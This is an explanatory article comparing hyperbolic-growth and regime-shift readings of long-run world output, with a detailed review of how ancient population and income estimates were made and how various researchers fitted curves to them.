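# One hyperbolic growth curve or a few regime shifts in long-run world output

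## The two readings and the mathematics behind them

Gross world product (GWP), or world GDP, is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. Economists have estimated it as far back as the beginnings of farming. The early figures are rough, but growth has clearly sped up a great deal since then. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The growth rate, the yearly percentage increase in GWP, averaged about 0.04 percent over the first ten thousand years of that series and nearly 4 percent after 1950.

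Doubling times make such numbers easier to compare. At a steady growth rate, output doubles in roughly 70 years divided by the rate in percent, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years. Roodman's series gives these averages:

| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1.6 to 78 | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 78 to 120 | 1,600 years |
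| 1000 to 1500 | 120 to 274 | 420 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 274 to 741 | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1950 | 741 to 5,318 | 46 years |
| 1950 to 2019 | 5,318 to 73,640 | 18 years |

Both sides agree that doubling times fell enormously, but they disagree about how. On the single-curve reading, the growth rate has risen continuously with the size of the economy, with many random fluctuations, and the industrial revolution continued an acceleration already under way. Extended forward, such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. On the regime reading, the world passed through a few long eras, each with its own typical growth rate, separated by comparatively quick changes such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, calls the two views "Stable Dynamics" and "Phase Transition" and leans, without much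 confidence, toward the regime reading.

The dispute entered arguments about AI because machines that do human work might accelerate growth again. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) names AI as the most plausible channel for a new economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues. The regime reading leads to the question of whether a still faster mode of growth could follow industry, which is raised in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*.

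### Total output and output per person

Gross world product (GWP) is population multiplied by income per person, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Before about 1800, nearly all of the growth came from population. In Roodman's figures, population rose about 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, from 4 million to just over a billion, while average income rose from $400 a year to $712. Population accounts for about nine tenths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Roodman's method guarantees part of this result, because nobody has measured incomes in 10,000 BCE and he sets them at a subsistence level of $400. Between 1820 and 2019, income contributed more, growing nearly fourteenfold while population grew about sevenfold.

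Economists call the older arrangement a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus. A better plough raises the harvest, the larger harvest keeps more children alive, and the larger population divides the harvest into portions about as small as before. Income per person stays near subsistence while total output and population rise together. Researchers can therefore use population as a proxy for output in the early millennia, as the economist Michael Kremer did in an influential 1993 paper.

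The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of the record. In the United States, output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7 percent a year, while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. US output per person therefore shows no acceleration to explain. The dispute is about acceleration in total world output over thousands of years.

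### Growth that rises with scale

The single-curve reading rests on one equation. With y for output,

growth rate of y = s × y^B

The constant s sets the overall pace. B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, size has no effect and the economy grows at the constant rate s, which is exponential growth. Any positive B gives hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. With B = 1, doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate. With B = 0.55, about the value Roodman estimates for GWP since 10,000 BCE, doubling the economy's size multiplies its growth rate by 1.46.

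An exponentially growing economy has a fixed doubling time, but in everyday speech people call any rapid growth "exponential", which obscures how it differs from hyperbolic growth. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who applied the hyperbolic equation to world population in 1960, saw that the two kinds of growth also imply different things about how people affect one another. If two separate populations each grow at 1 percent a year, their combined population also grows at 1 percent, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. Under hyperbolic growth, where B is above zero, joining the two makes the whole grow faster than either did alone. Anyone who uses the equation therefore assumes that something passes between the populations. The usual candidate is ideas, because more people have more of them and everyone can copy them.

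That assumption does not fit the world before 1500 well, when the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact. Roodman answers that Eurasia makes up so much of the total throughout the series that using Eurasia alone changes little.

The size of B matters too. Garfinkel at first defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), close to what Kremer had found for population. Roodman objected in a comment that any positive B produces acceleration and a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 leaves the main question open. Garfinkel agreed. But a B barely above zero would give the single-curve reading little support. With B = 0.1, the growth rate would have risen only about threefold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, whereas the recorded rise is around a hundredfold. Garfinkel's own condition was that reliable population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 should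 give an estimate of B not significantly below 0.5.

The equation has an exact solution. Starting from output y₀ at time zero,

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The part inside the brackets is simpler than it looks. It is output raised to a negative power, a quantity that shrinks as output grows, and it shrinks by the same amount, sB, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line has to reach zero, and when this one does, output is infinite. The date is

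t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

and mathematicians call it a finite-time singularity. An exponential curve also passes any level one cares to name, given long enough. The hyperbolic curve passes all of them before a fixed date, or, in the economist Robert Solow's joke about such models, "before Christmas". Nobody in this dispute expects infinite output. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation has left the range in which it is accurate, which still allows for a very large increase before that point.

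### The doubling-time rule

The formula for t_c depends on s, which has no intuitive meaning, but doubling times give the same answer. Since y^(−B) falls at a constant speed, and each doubling of output multiplies it by 2^(−B), each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If the doubling that begins now takes T years, the time left until the singularity is the sum of all the doublings still to come:

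T + T × 2^(−B) + T × 2^(−2B) + … = T / (1 − 2^(−B))

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last by a constant factor. If the next doubling takes time T and B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the time left before the singularity is 2T. With B = 0.55, each takes 68 percent as long, and the time left is about 3.2T. With B = 0.1, it is about 15T. The time left grows without limit as B approaches zero, because growth approaches an exponential, which has no singularity.

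World output doubled in 19 years, from $36.8 trillion in 2000 to $73.6 trillion in 2019. On a curve with B = 0.55 and no shocks, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite near 2060. This illustration is fragile. It assumes that growth from 2000 to 2019 lay exactly on the curve, and if the doubling had taken 22 years instead of 19, that date would move to about 2069.

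Extended backward, the same curve reaches $1.6 billion around 13,000 BCE, about three thousand years earlier than in Roodman's series. That is surprisingly close for a curve matched to a single modern doubling, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the value of B came from the full series.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a looser version of the rule in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. He said that in models of this type the expected wait is a small multiple of the current doubling time, and chance can lengthen or shorten the wait by about one doubling time. When doublings took centuries, the timing was therefore uncertain by centuries. He guessed, without checking, that a forecast made in the year 1000 would have had a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years for the timing of the industrial revolution.

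The rule also shows why a plain graph of GWP can't determine which reading is right. A smooth hyperbolic curve looks flat for thousands of years and then seems to rise suddenly, because its last several doublings occupy a tiny part of the time axis. A sudden-looking takeoff is therefore not evidence of a regime shift. If output and the time remaining before the singularity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it are equally spaced, the hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line. On Roodman's graph of this kind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from that line.

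### What counts as a regime shift

The regime reading needs an equally careful definition, since anyone can cut a rising curve into pieces and call each piece an era. A growth regime is a long period with its own typical growth rate and its own sources of growth. A regime shift is a change between regimes that is short compared with the regimes on either side. Within a regime, the growth rate should not keep climbing as the economy gets larger. When the rate jumps, something about how the economy works should have changed. Garfinkel suggests the removal of a barrier, the crossing of a tipping point or the start of a new feedback loop.

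A three-century move to industry is short compared with nearly ten thousand years of farming, but it is harder to say whether it is short compared with the industrial regime, which has lasted only about two centuries so far.

In the simplest version of the regime-shift reading, each regime grows exponentially and world output is their sum. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted models of this kind to two million years of output, with hunting, farming and industry as the regimes, or "modes". The growth rate of such a sum is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A fast-growing new mode therefore hardly affects world growth while its share is tiny, but world growth approaches the new mode's rate as that mode comes to make up nearly all output.

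If the old mode is almost stationary compared with the new one, the new mode needs a little over six of its own doublings to go from a tenth of output to nine tenths. At one doubling every 20 years, that takes about 127 years, which is very quick by the standards of the old mode. But Hanson finds that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or only about eight doublings, so the changeover takes up much of the new mode's growth. A plain sum of exponentials therefore gives rather gradual shifts. It also needs six numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each of three modes, while the hyperbola needs three.

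The successive S-curves variant does not assume that growth is steady within a regime. A breakthrough sets off a burst of growth, which fades as its possibilities run out, and the economy slows until the next breakthrough. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's post, described single innovations in similar terms. The first few hundred farms to replace the plough with the tractor gain a great deal, later adopters gain less, and eventually every farm has one. But Howes also thinks that overall growth consists of a great many such boosts, close enough together in the past two or three centuries to look exponential. This is a difficulty for the variant because, as Christiano warned, an account with too many separate causes "starts to get continuous again". S-curves support the regime reading only if a few of them are much larger than all the rest.

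Garfinkel thinks the most likely of the alternatives is a messier picture, in which the growth rate followed no simple pattern within each era but stayed under a rough ceiling that rose in steps. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate capital as settled farmers could, and farmers had to get almost all their energy from plants and animals until fossil fuels removed that limit. This picture is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any path between the steps would fit it. Christiano objected that revolutions nobody can describe in advance add little to the expectation that growth sometimes accelerates and may do so again. Garfinkel replied that this degree of ignorance might be the correct position.

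The two readings differ most clearly over the millennia between the spread of farming and the rise of industry. The single curve requires growth rates to drift upward throughout that period, and the regime variants do not. Garfinkel therefore tests the readings on the period before 1500, since both allow for rapid growth afterwards. Christiano gives the five centuries after 1500 about as much weight as the ten millennia before them, because he expects the timing of accelerations to depend on the number of doublings rather than the number of years. The years since 1500 make up about 4 percent of the time since 10,000 BCE but contain 8 of the roughly 15 doublings in Roodman's series. The other seven, on which Garfinkel's test depends, come from the least reliable part of the record.

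## How estimates of ancient population and output are made

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, and no country took a modern census before the late eighteenth century. Every early figure for GWP is therefore an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. Most of the population figures for years before 1500 go back to two publications, from 1960 and 1978, and most of the income figures follow from a rule that somebody chose. These methods matter because the period before 1500 is where the two readings disagree about the shape of the record.

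### The population figures

Genes and archaeological remains carry some information about past populations. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, surveyed the available datasets and judged both kinds of evidence too unreliable or too patchy to give a world total over many millennia. The estimates are therefore what Newberry calls "educated guess-work". At its best, this means adding up specialists' regional estimates and adjusting them for stated reasons.

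The standard population figures for the time before farming come from Edward Deevey's 1960 article in *Scientific American*. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He reached the figure for 300,000 BCE by assuming that people occupied 85 million square kilometres at a density of 0.012 per square kilometre. Kremer adopted all three figures. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (De Long, 1998), the first output series to reach back that far, took them from Kremer.

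Deevey's population numbers remain in use because nobody has clearly improved on them. Hanson dismissed them as "forty year old speculations" and used two newer estimates, but Roodman checked these and found them no better. The first, a genetic estimate of 20,000 people two million years ago, covers only the breeding population from which modern humans descend, which may be far smaller than the number of people then alive. The second, half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BCE, came from multiplying a population density by an area, as Deevey's numbers did, and the multiplication appears to be wrong. The stated density and area give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had made the estimate, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error. Taken at face value, the corrected figure would mean that humanity shrank by more than half before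 farming began.

The main source for population estimates from 10,000 BCE onward is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They admitted, half-jokingly, that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. They wrote that their figures for Poland before the fourteenth century rested only on general ideas about likely population densities. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. For the world before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorillas, which Newberry cites as an example of a highly questionable leap.

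Where McEvedy and Jones had no counts for their atlas, they often estimated how many people a given kind of economy could support. Economists who use those estimates as a proxy for output are reasoning in a circle, because the estimates came from a judgment about the economy.

The second feature is an assumption about the shape of growth. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the ancient historian's blog Book and Sword, objects that McEvedy and Jones tended to assume exponential growth and chose their numbers to fit. They did defend their world total for 1 CE partly by saying that it fit an exponentially rising curve better. Anyone who uses their atlas to show steady growth is therefore recovering their assumption if they meant "exponential" strictly, and the same is true of anyone who uses it to show acceleration if they meant only a curve that gets steeper.

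### Why agreement between the series proves little

Roodman notes that published population series rarely differ by more than 30 percent where they overlap, and he attributes this to authors copying, adjusting and extending earlier figures. De Long wrote that his choice of source did not matter, since nearly all of the estimates were close together, but that this agreement did not show they were correct. The exception he knew of was an estimate for around 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the rest.

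Population series that agree may largely repeat a single estimate, because their compilers drew on one another's figures. Newberry traced this borrowing. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates from decades earlier, especially a 1948 work by Russell. Kremer used McEvedy and Jones, as did the economist Angus Maddison, who filled gaps in his data after 1500 with their figures and used them much more extensively for earlier years. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben worked separately from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, but he said he lacked the time and means to gather new data. He collated published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and "extended it into the past". Newberry couldn't find the source of the United Nations' figures for the years before 1950.

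The spread is much wider where historians argue from separate evidence. According to Book and Sword, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some Roman census figures survive. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. So the narrow spread of the world totals is a poor guide to their accuracy. Nielsen (2015) concludes in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* that world population never stagnated, which is a very strong claim to base on such uncertain estimates.

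Copying can also produce spurious events in the data. Collins (2011), in *World population 500BC*, examined an apparent population surge around 500 BCE that several bloggers, including Hanson, had asked about. The chart they were discussing used a low estimate that the US Census Bureau had assembled from several sources. McEvedy and Jones supplied every figure between 5000 BCE and 700 CE except the one for 400 BCE, which came from Biraben. The surge, which could easily have been counted as a regime shift, became a gentle rise once Collins separated the two sources.

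In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports a problem more damaging than any single splice. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The version of Kremer's series that De Long printed gives eleven dates for that period, over which population grows from 4 million to 123 million. A statistical procedure treats the estimates for these dates as eleven observations, but if Garfinkel is right, they contain about as much information as one person's sketch of how population might have grown.

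HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, is not an independent check either. Newberry slightly prefers it to the atlas, but describes its population figures as essentially those of McEvedy and Jones with better recent data. HYDE's compilers added error ranges, which Roodman reports as plus or minus 100 percent in 10,000 BCE, 75 percent in 1 CE, 25 percent in 1700 and 5 percent in 1900. These are better read as rough indications of uncertainty than as confidence intervals, because the compilers attached no probabilities to them and the range for 10,000 BCE extends down to a population of zero. Roodman uses the ranges as weights, so the oldest observations count a third as much as modern ones.

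The ranges are wide enough that population growth could have sped up, slowed down or stayed the same after 1 CE. Kremer's series has 170 million people in 1 CE and 610 million in 1700. If the errors in these two figures ran in opposite directions, population could have grown by a factor of as little as 1.5 or as much as 18 between those dates, for a doubling time of 2,700 or 400 years. In the same series, the average doubling time over the ten thousand years before 1 CE is about 1,850 years.

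### From population to output

Income per person is even harder to estimate than population. The central figures are Maddison's. An appendix to his book *The World Economy* gave aggregate estimates going back to the year 1, and his later tables have world averages for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for more frequent dates after that. Some of the early growth in this kind of work is assumed. De Long describes a procedure for 1500 to 1820 that he says Maddison preferred. It holds income per person constant in Asia and Africa, and raises it by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and by 0.2 percent a year in Western Europe. Holding income at subsistence before 1500 completes the series, so the abrupt change in growth at 1500 is a result of the procedure.

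Economic historians disagree about whether Maddison's early figures should count as evidence. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms*, rejects them as inconsistent with the logic of a Malthusian economy. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, defends them as a painstaking attempt to base estimates of long-run incomes on evidence, and calls Clark's Malthusianism "more evangelical than empirical". If historians accept only data that fit Malthusian theory, they can't then use those data to support it, though Clark may well be right that incomes barely changed.

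The Maddison Project, the group of scholars that continues Maddison's work, has not settled the matter. In its 2020 revision, the project estimated that pre-industrial Europe was richer and grew more slowly than Maddison had thought. But Newberry found no sound way to turn the project's early regional figures into a world total, since adding them up gives odd results that suggest some places are missing. Roodman therefore used Maddison's older world averages as his base and took only revisions for Western Europe from the project.

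De Long tried to calculate early incomes from population instead. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income. In a Malthusian economy, fast population growth is a sign that incomes are above subsistence. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to read income off population growth. His tables imply a rule of roughly

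income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in percent a year

so a population that isn't growing has an income of about $340.

Roodman reverse-engineered the figures and found that De Long had calculated the growth rate at each date by averaging three rates, one for the interval before the date and two for the intervals after it. The average did not adjust for the intervals' different lengths. For 1500, the rates are 0.19 percent for 1400 to 1500, 0.25 percent for 1500 to 1600, and zero for 1600 to 1650. Their simple average is 0.148 percent, which gives De Long's figure of $512. Weighting the rates by the number of years, so that the 50 years without growth count half as much as each century, would give about $546.

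This method can distort the shape of the record in several ways:

- Population errors enter twice, first through the number of people and then through their income. If a mistaken figure makes population seem to spurt, the rule adds a spurt in income on top. A rise in population growth from zero to 0.1 percent a year adds about a third to income, so the method also exaggerates any real speeding-up.
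- Averaging spreads a sudden change over centuries. Because two of the three rates come from after the date, income starts to respond before the change has happened. A sharp regime shift would look more gradual than it was.
- The link itself may not hold for earlier times. Roodman points out that De Long measured it while the world was leaving the Malthusian economy and then applied it to the millennia spent inside one. Several of the points behind the fit, including those for 1850 and 1940, were also imputations.

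De Long's last step adjusts for new goods, because conventional price adjustments don't capture the difference between an economy that can make antibiotics and one that can't. De Long estimated that three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 if spread evenly over two centuries, and shortens the average doubling time of world output from 1800 to 2000 from 34 years to 25. Roodman objects that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. An adjustment that starts in 1800 makes the industrial revolution look more like a break than the underlying figures do.

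De Long also published a series without this adjustment, which he called "ex-Nordhaus" because an argument by the economist William Nordhaus had inspired the adjustment. Newberry considers this series the best available guide to world income over the long run. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used the series in *Historical economic growth trends* to relate growth to the size of the economy, but acknowledged that it had not analysed the estimates in depth.

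Roodman chose a simpler method. He set income at $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and used Maddison's averages from 1 CE onward. Between those dates, he made income change in proportion to population, with both on a logarithmic scale. Income rises from $400 to $467 over that period while population grows more than fortyfold, so output grows about 1.04 times as fast as population throughout. Any acceleration or slowdown in his output series over those ten thousand years therefore comes from the population figures. The series would not show a sudden improvement in living standards even if one took place.

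The Black Death shows how much such rules can matter. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, because population fell, as Roodman himself points out. In De Long's series it rises from $331 to $476, which looks more realistic but results from how he averages. His average for 1300 already includes the population losses of 1340 to 1400, which lowers his income estimate for a date decades before the plague. His average for 1400 includes the recovery of the next two centuries.

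### One population series with different incomes

De Long made his estimates before Maddison published world averages for the years before 1820, so the two can be compared. The table combines each set of incomes with the same population figures of 170 million in 1 CE, 265 million in 1000 and 425 million in 1500. The last row shows the result if income stayed constant.

| Income series | Income in 1 CE | Income in 1000 | Income in 1500 | Output growth per year, 1 to 1000 | Output growth per year, 1000 to 1500 |
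|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | $467 | $453 | $566 | 0.041% | 0.139% |
| De Long, without quality adjustment | $404 | $494 | $512 | 0.065% | 0.102% |
| No change in income | – | – | – | 0.044% | 0.094% |

Maddison estimates that income fell slightly for a thousand years and then rose by a quarter. De Long estimates that most of the rise came in the first thousand years, with very little afterwards. The growth rate of output more than triples after the year 1000 with Maddison's incomes, rises by a little over half with De Long's, and roughly doubles if income is held constant.

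On a hyperbolic curve with a scale exponent of 0.55 and no shocks, the growth rate would rise by a factor of about 1.4 between these two periods. De Long's incomes imply a rise close to that, while Maddison's suggest that growth was very slow until about 1000 and then jumped. Neither series fits the simplest regime interpretation, in which the growth rate stays constant throughout the farming era. The difference between the two series comes entirely from incomes that nobody observed. Roodman counts the mismatch against De Long's method, which is fair as far as direction goes, but Maddison's figures are estimates too. The choice matters less over the full series, where switching to De Long's data lowers Roodman's estimate of the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.52.

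### What poor data can still establish

Defenders of the long series don't claim that the individual figures are accurate. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, Roodman points out that ancient China and Rome conducted censuses, so scholars have some data to work from. He adds that because incomes before 1800 were near subsistence, population is the main thing to get right.

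A stronger defence is that errors affect average growth rates less over longer periods. Even if the figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, average population growth from then to 1 CE would still be between about 0.014 and 0.06 percent a year, compared with nearly 1 percent from 1800 to 2000. No plausible correction to the ancient figures could raise early growth to the modern rate.

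In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano used this reasoning to argue that growth also accelerated within the farming era. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth in the ten thousand years before 1 CE. If income per person was constant, the world population in 10,000 BCE would then have been about 13,000, far below any estimate. Growth must therefore have been slower on average before 1 CE than afterward.

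The argument works well against errors in the earliest figure but less well against errors in the figure for 1 CE, which is the end of one period and the start of the next. Christiano accepted that the population estimate for 1 CE could be wrong by enough to remove most of the contrast. Garfinkel separately objected that even if the data were accurate, faster average growth in one period might be chance rather than part of a trend.

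The defence therefore holds best for the contrast between the farming era as a whole and the last two centuries, which both readings accept. It is much weaker for changes in the pace of growth within the farming era, where they disagree. Testing later centuries instead helps only partly. Garfinkel notes that population figures for most of the world between 1500 and 1800 are still "guesstimates". He is confident that growth was much faster in that period than between 1200 and 1500, but not about the exact shape of the curve. He also recalls that, as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

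## Fitting one curve to population and output over time

The most direct test for hyperbolic growth is to draw a hyperbola through the estimated levels of population or output and see how closely it fits. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, did this for population. They collected 24 estimates from the time of Christ almost to their own day, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares procedure then chose the curve's height, its exponent and the date on which it reaches infinity:

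population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (years left)^0.99

The fitted curve becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was November 13. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the exact day a joke. The curve's scale exponent, B, is 1.01.

Demographers at the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. In their standard model, the logistic curve, a larger population competes harder for food and space until its numbers level off, as happens with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate can instead form coalitions, and that in the limit humanity plays something like a two-player game against nature. They reasoned that a larger coalition plays better, so their model lets the growth rate rise with population. They pointed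 to the growth of cities and mass communication but did not measure interaction, so the support for this idea comes almost entirely from the curve's fit to the population data.

The fit looked very good, with estimates differing from the curve by about 7 percent on average despite several technological revolutions over those two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those errors are roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time then remaining. But all three would have needed to know that the curve was a hyperbola. Population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, but has since fallen below it.

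The formula does much worse against other estimates of the ancient population. It gives 95 million people in 1 CE, where Kremer's series has 170 million, and 16 million in 10,000 BCE, about four times the usual figure. Population therefore grew sixfold over those ten thousand years on the curve, compared with about fortyfold in the data. The comparison is a little unfair, because von Foerster and colleagues fitted only the later period and extended the curve backward for fun, noting that it put the first human 200 billion years ago.

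### A singularity as a coming change of regime

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated the exercise with newer population figures, De Long's output series and several stock indices. They found that a direct fit has many solutions whose average errors differ by only a few percent, too little to choose between them. They therefore fixed the end date first and plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the years remaining. A hyperbola appears as a straight line on this plot, and its slope gives the exponent. End dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all gave tolerably straight lines.

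When they estimated the end date from the data, they got 2078, with an exponent equivalent to B = 0.53. They then added waves that shorten by a constant factor as the end date approaches. This version gave 2056 and a B of about 0.7, and it cut the average error to roughly a quarter of its previous size. But the formula has seven adjustable constants, and only four of the population figures are for 1500 or earlier. They refitted it to eight versions of the data and settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years, although the version ending in 1970 disagreed with the rest.

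For output, Johansen and Sornette fitted the power law to the logarithm of world GDP instead of GDP itself, partly to reduce the effect of inflation, although De Long had already adjusted his figures for prices. With an exponent of −1, about the value they found for the stock indices, the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm of output. That curve has a singularity but isn't hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same equation to illustrate this distinction. It also describes doubly exponential growth, which accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any date. An upward bend in the logarithm of output therefore rules out steady exponential growth but is consistent with several kinds of acceleration, some of which have no singularity.

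Johansen and Sornette read the singularity in their equation as the approximate date of an abrupt change to a new regime, not as a forecast of infinite population or output. They drew on physics, where a singularity in an equation often marks a phase transition. They compared the process to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970, about 80 years before their date, and they took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun.

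On this view, one law governed the past and the regime shift still lies ahead. The view is coherent but hard to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown that started eighty years early would support it. It also does not imply anything definite about the next regime. Johansen and Sornette's candidates included a severe recession, a society in balance with nature, and renewed acceleration after people settle other planets.

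### Plotting the reciprocal of output

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, used a plot that needs no end date. If B = 1, the reciprocal of output (one divided by output) follows a falling straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Nielsen plotted Maddison's estimates this way and found that world output from 1000 to 1955 lay close to the line

1 / output = 0.01684 − 0.000008539 × year

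with output in billions of 1990 dollars. The line reaches zero in 1972. Output left it around 1955 and has grown more slowly since.

Nielsen was arguing against the economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory, in which a long Malthusian stagnation ends in a takeoff, around 1750 in richer regions and around 1900 in poorer ones. A takeoff should bend the line sharply downward. Nielsen saw no such bend in the world data or in any region, and concluded that there had been no stagnation and no takeoff. He argued that people mistake the shape of the hyperbola for a takeoff.

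Nielsen's definition of a takeoff is narrow, however. It requires a sudden change from stagnation to growth at the date Galor's theory predicts, so a jump from slow to fast growth doesn't count. He found two such jumps. Africa's line became 4.2 times as steep around 1820, and Latin America's became 3.9 times as steep between 1500 and 1600, though he was less sure of the earlier Latin American line. He attributed the African jump to colonisation and linked the Latin American one to the Spanish conquest. Both could be regime shifts, so his search for takeoffs does not rule out the regime interpretation.

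The regional results also make it harder to interpret the world line as a law. Nielsen's line for the former Soviet Union reaches zero in 1897, Western Europe's in 1929 and Asia's in 2040. If every region had stayed on its own line, the world total would have become infinite in 1897. The world total could follow one line until 1955 only because the regions departed from theirs at different times.

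A more basic problem is that the reciprocal plot gives the most space to the smallest and oldest values. If output were 50 percent higher than the line implies, the point for the year 1000 would move by about a sixth of the height of a plot that starts in 1 CE, while the point for 1913 would move by one hundredth. The plot therefore magnifies errors in medieval figures that Maddison partly assumed, and squeezes industrial-era growth into a thin strip along the bottom, where a change would be hard to see.

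Nielsen acknowledged the magnification and also checked his fits on logarithmic plots, which reduces the problem. But his fit to world output leaves out the estimate for 1 CE, which is 77 percent above the curve. Without that estimate, the line is fitted to only two dates up to 1500. He suggested that more data might show whether the discrepancy matters. The method also assumes B = 1 from the start, and an economy with B = 0.55 would produce a bend on the same plot.

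Nielsen applied the method to population over the past 12,000 years and needed two main lines. The line for 10,000 to 500 BCE is 6.5 times as steep as the line for the years after 500 CE. He placed a thousand-year transition to slower growth between them. His constants imply that population on the earlier line would become infinite around 100 CE, so anyone using this method in 500 BCE would have forecast a singularity about six centuries away.

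The break may come from the data. Nielsen used figures from the US Census Bureau and a closely related compilation. Collins found that a Census Bureau series joins different sources around 500 BCE, and Nielsen may have fitted that join.

### Exponential growth first and hyperbolic growth later

Yakovenko's study combines parts of both readings. He used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, taking the figures before 1800 from HYDE, and did not study output. Until about 3000 BCE he found roughly exponential growth with a time constant of 2,800 years, which is the time population takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. The doubling time was therefore about 1,900 years. After 3000 BCE, population rose increasingly far above the exponential line. One equation describes both periods:

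growth rate = (1 / 2,800) × (1 + population / 390 million)

Growth is nearly exponential when population is far below 390 million, because the second term hardly matters. As population rises far above that level, the growth rate gradually becomes nearly proportional to population, as on a hyperbolic curve with B = 1. Yakovenko's curve passes 390 million in 1191 and would reach infinity in 3130.

The first curve fits until about 1700. The second, fitted from then until 2000, uses the same equation with a time constant of 593 years and a threshold of 443 million. It soon becomes a nearly pure hyperbola that approaches infinity in 2030. The two curves cross in 1693, at a population of 580 million, and the growth rate there jumps from 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year. If the first curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, a tenth of the actual number.

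The gradual acceleration before 1700 supports the single-curve reading, because it suggests that a larger population was already growing faster during the farming era. The fourfold jump and the early exponential growth support the regime reading. Yakovenko stresses that the fast hyperbola applies only after 1700, not to all of human history as von Foerster and others had assumed.

Both findings have weaknesses. HYDE's early figures come largely from McEvedy and Jones, so the exponential phase may be their assumption. Yakovenko fitted two separate curves and took the date of the switch from where they cross, so his method was bound to produce a sharp change. He did not test this fit against a single smooth curve with another exponent. But a single hyperbola that passes through 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE and 6 billion in 1999, with a singularity in 2050, gives only about 46 million people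 in 1 CE. Large random shocks would have to explain why the standard estimate is nearly four times as high.

Yakovenko attributes the switch to fossil fuels. He found a nearly linear relationship between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This is modest evidence, since any two quantities that accelerate together for three centuries can produce a similar line. The timing also fits poorly, because the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution, 1760 to 1840, begin almost seventy years after his switch.

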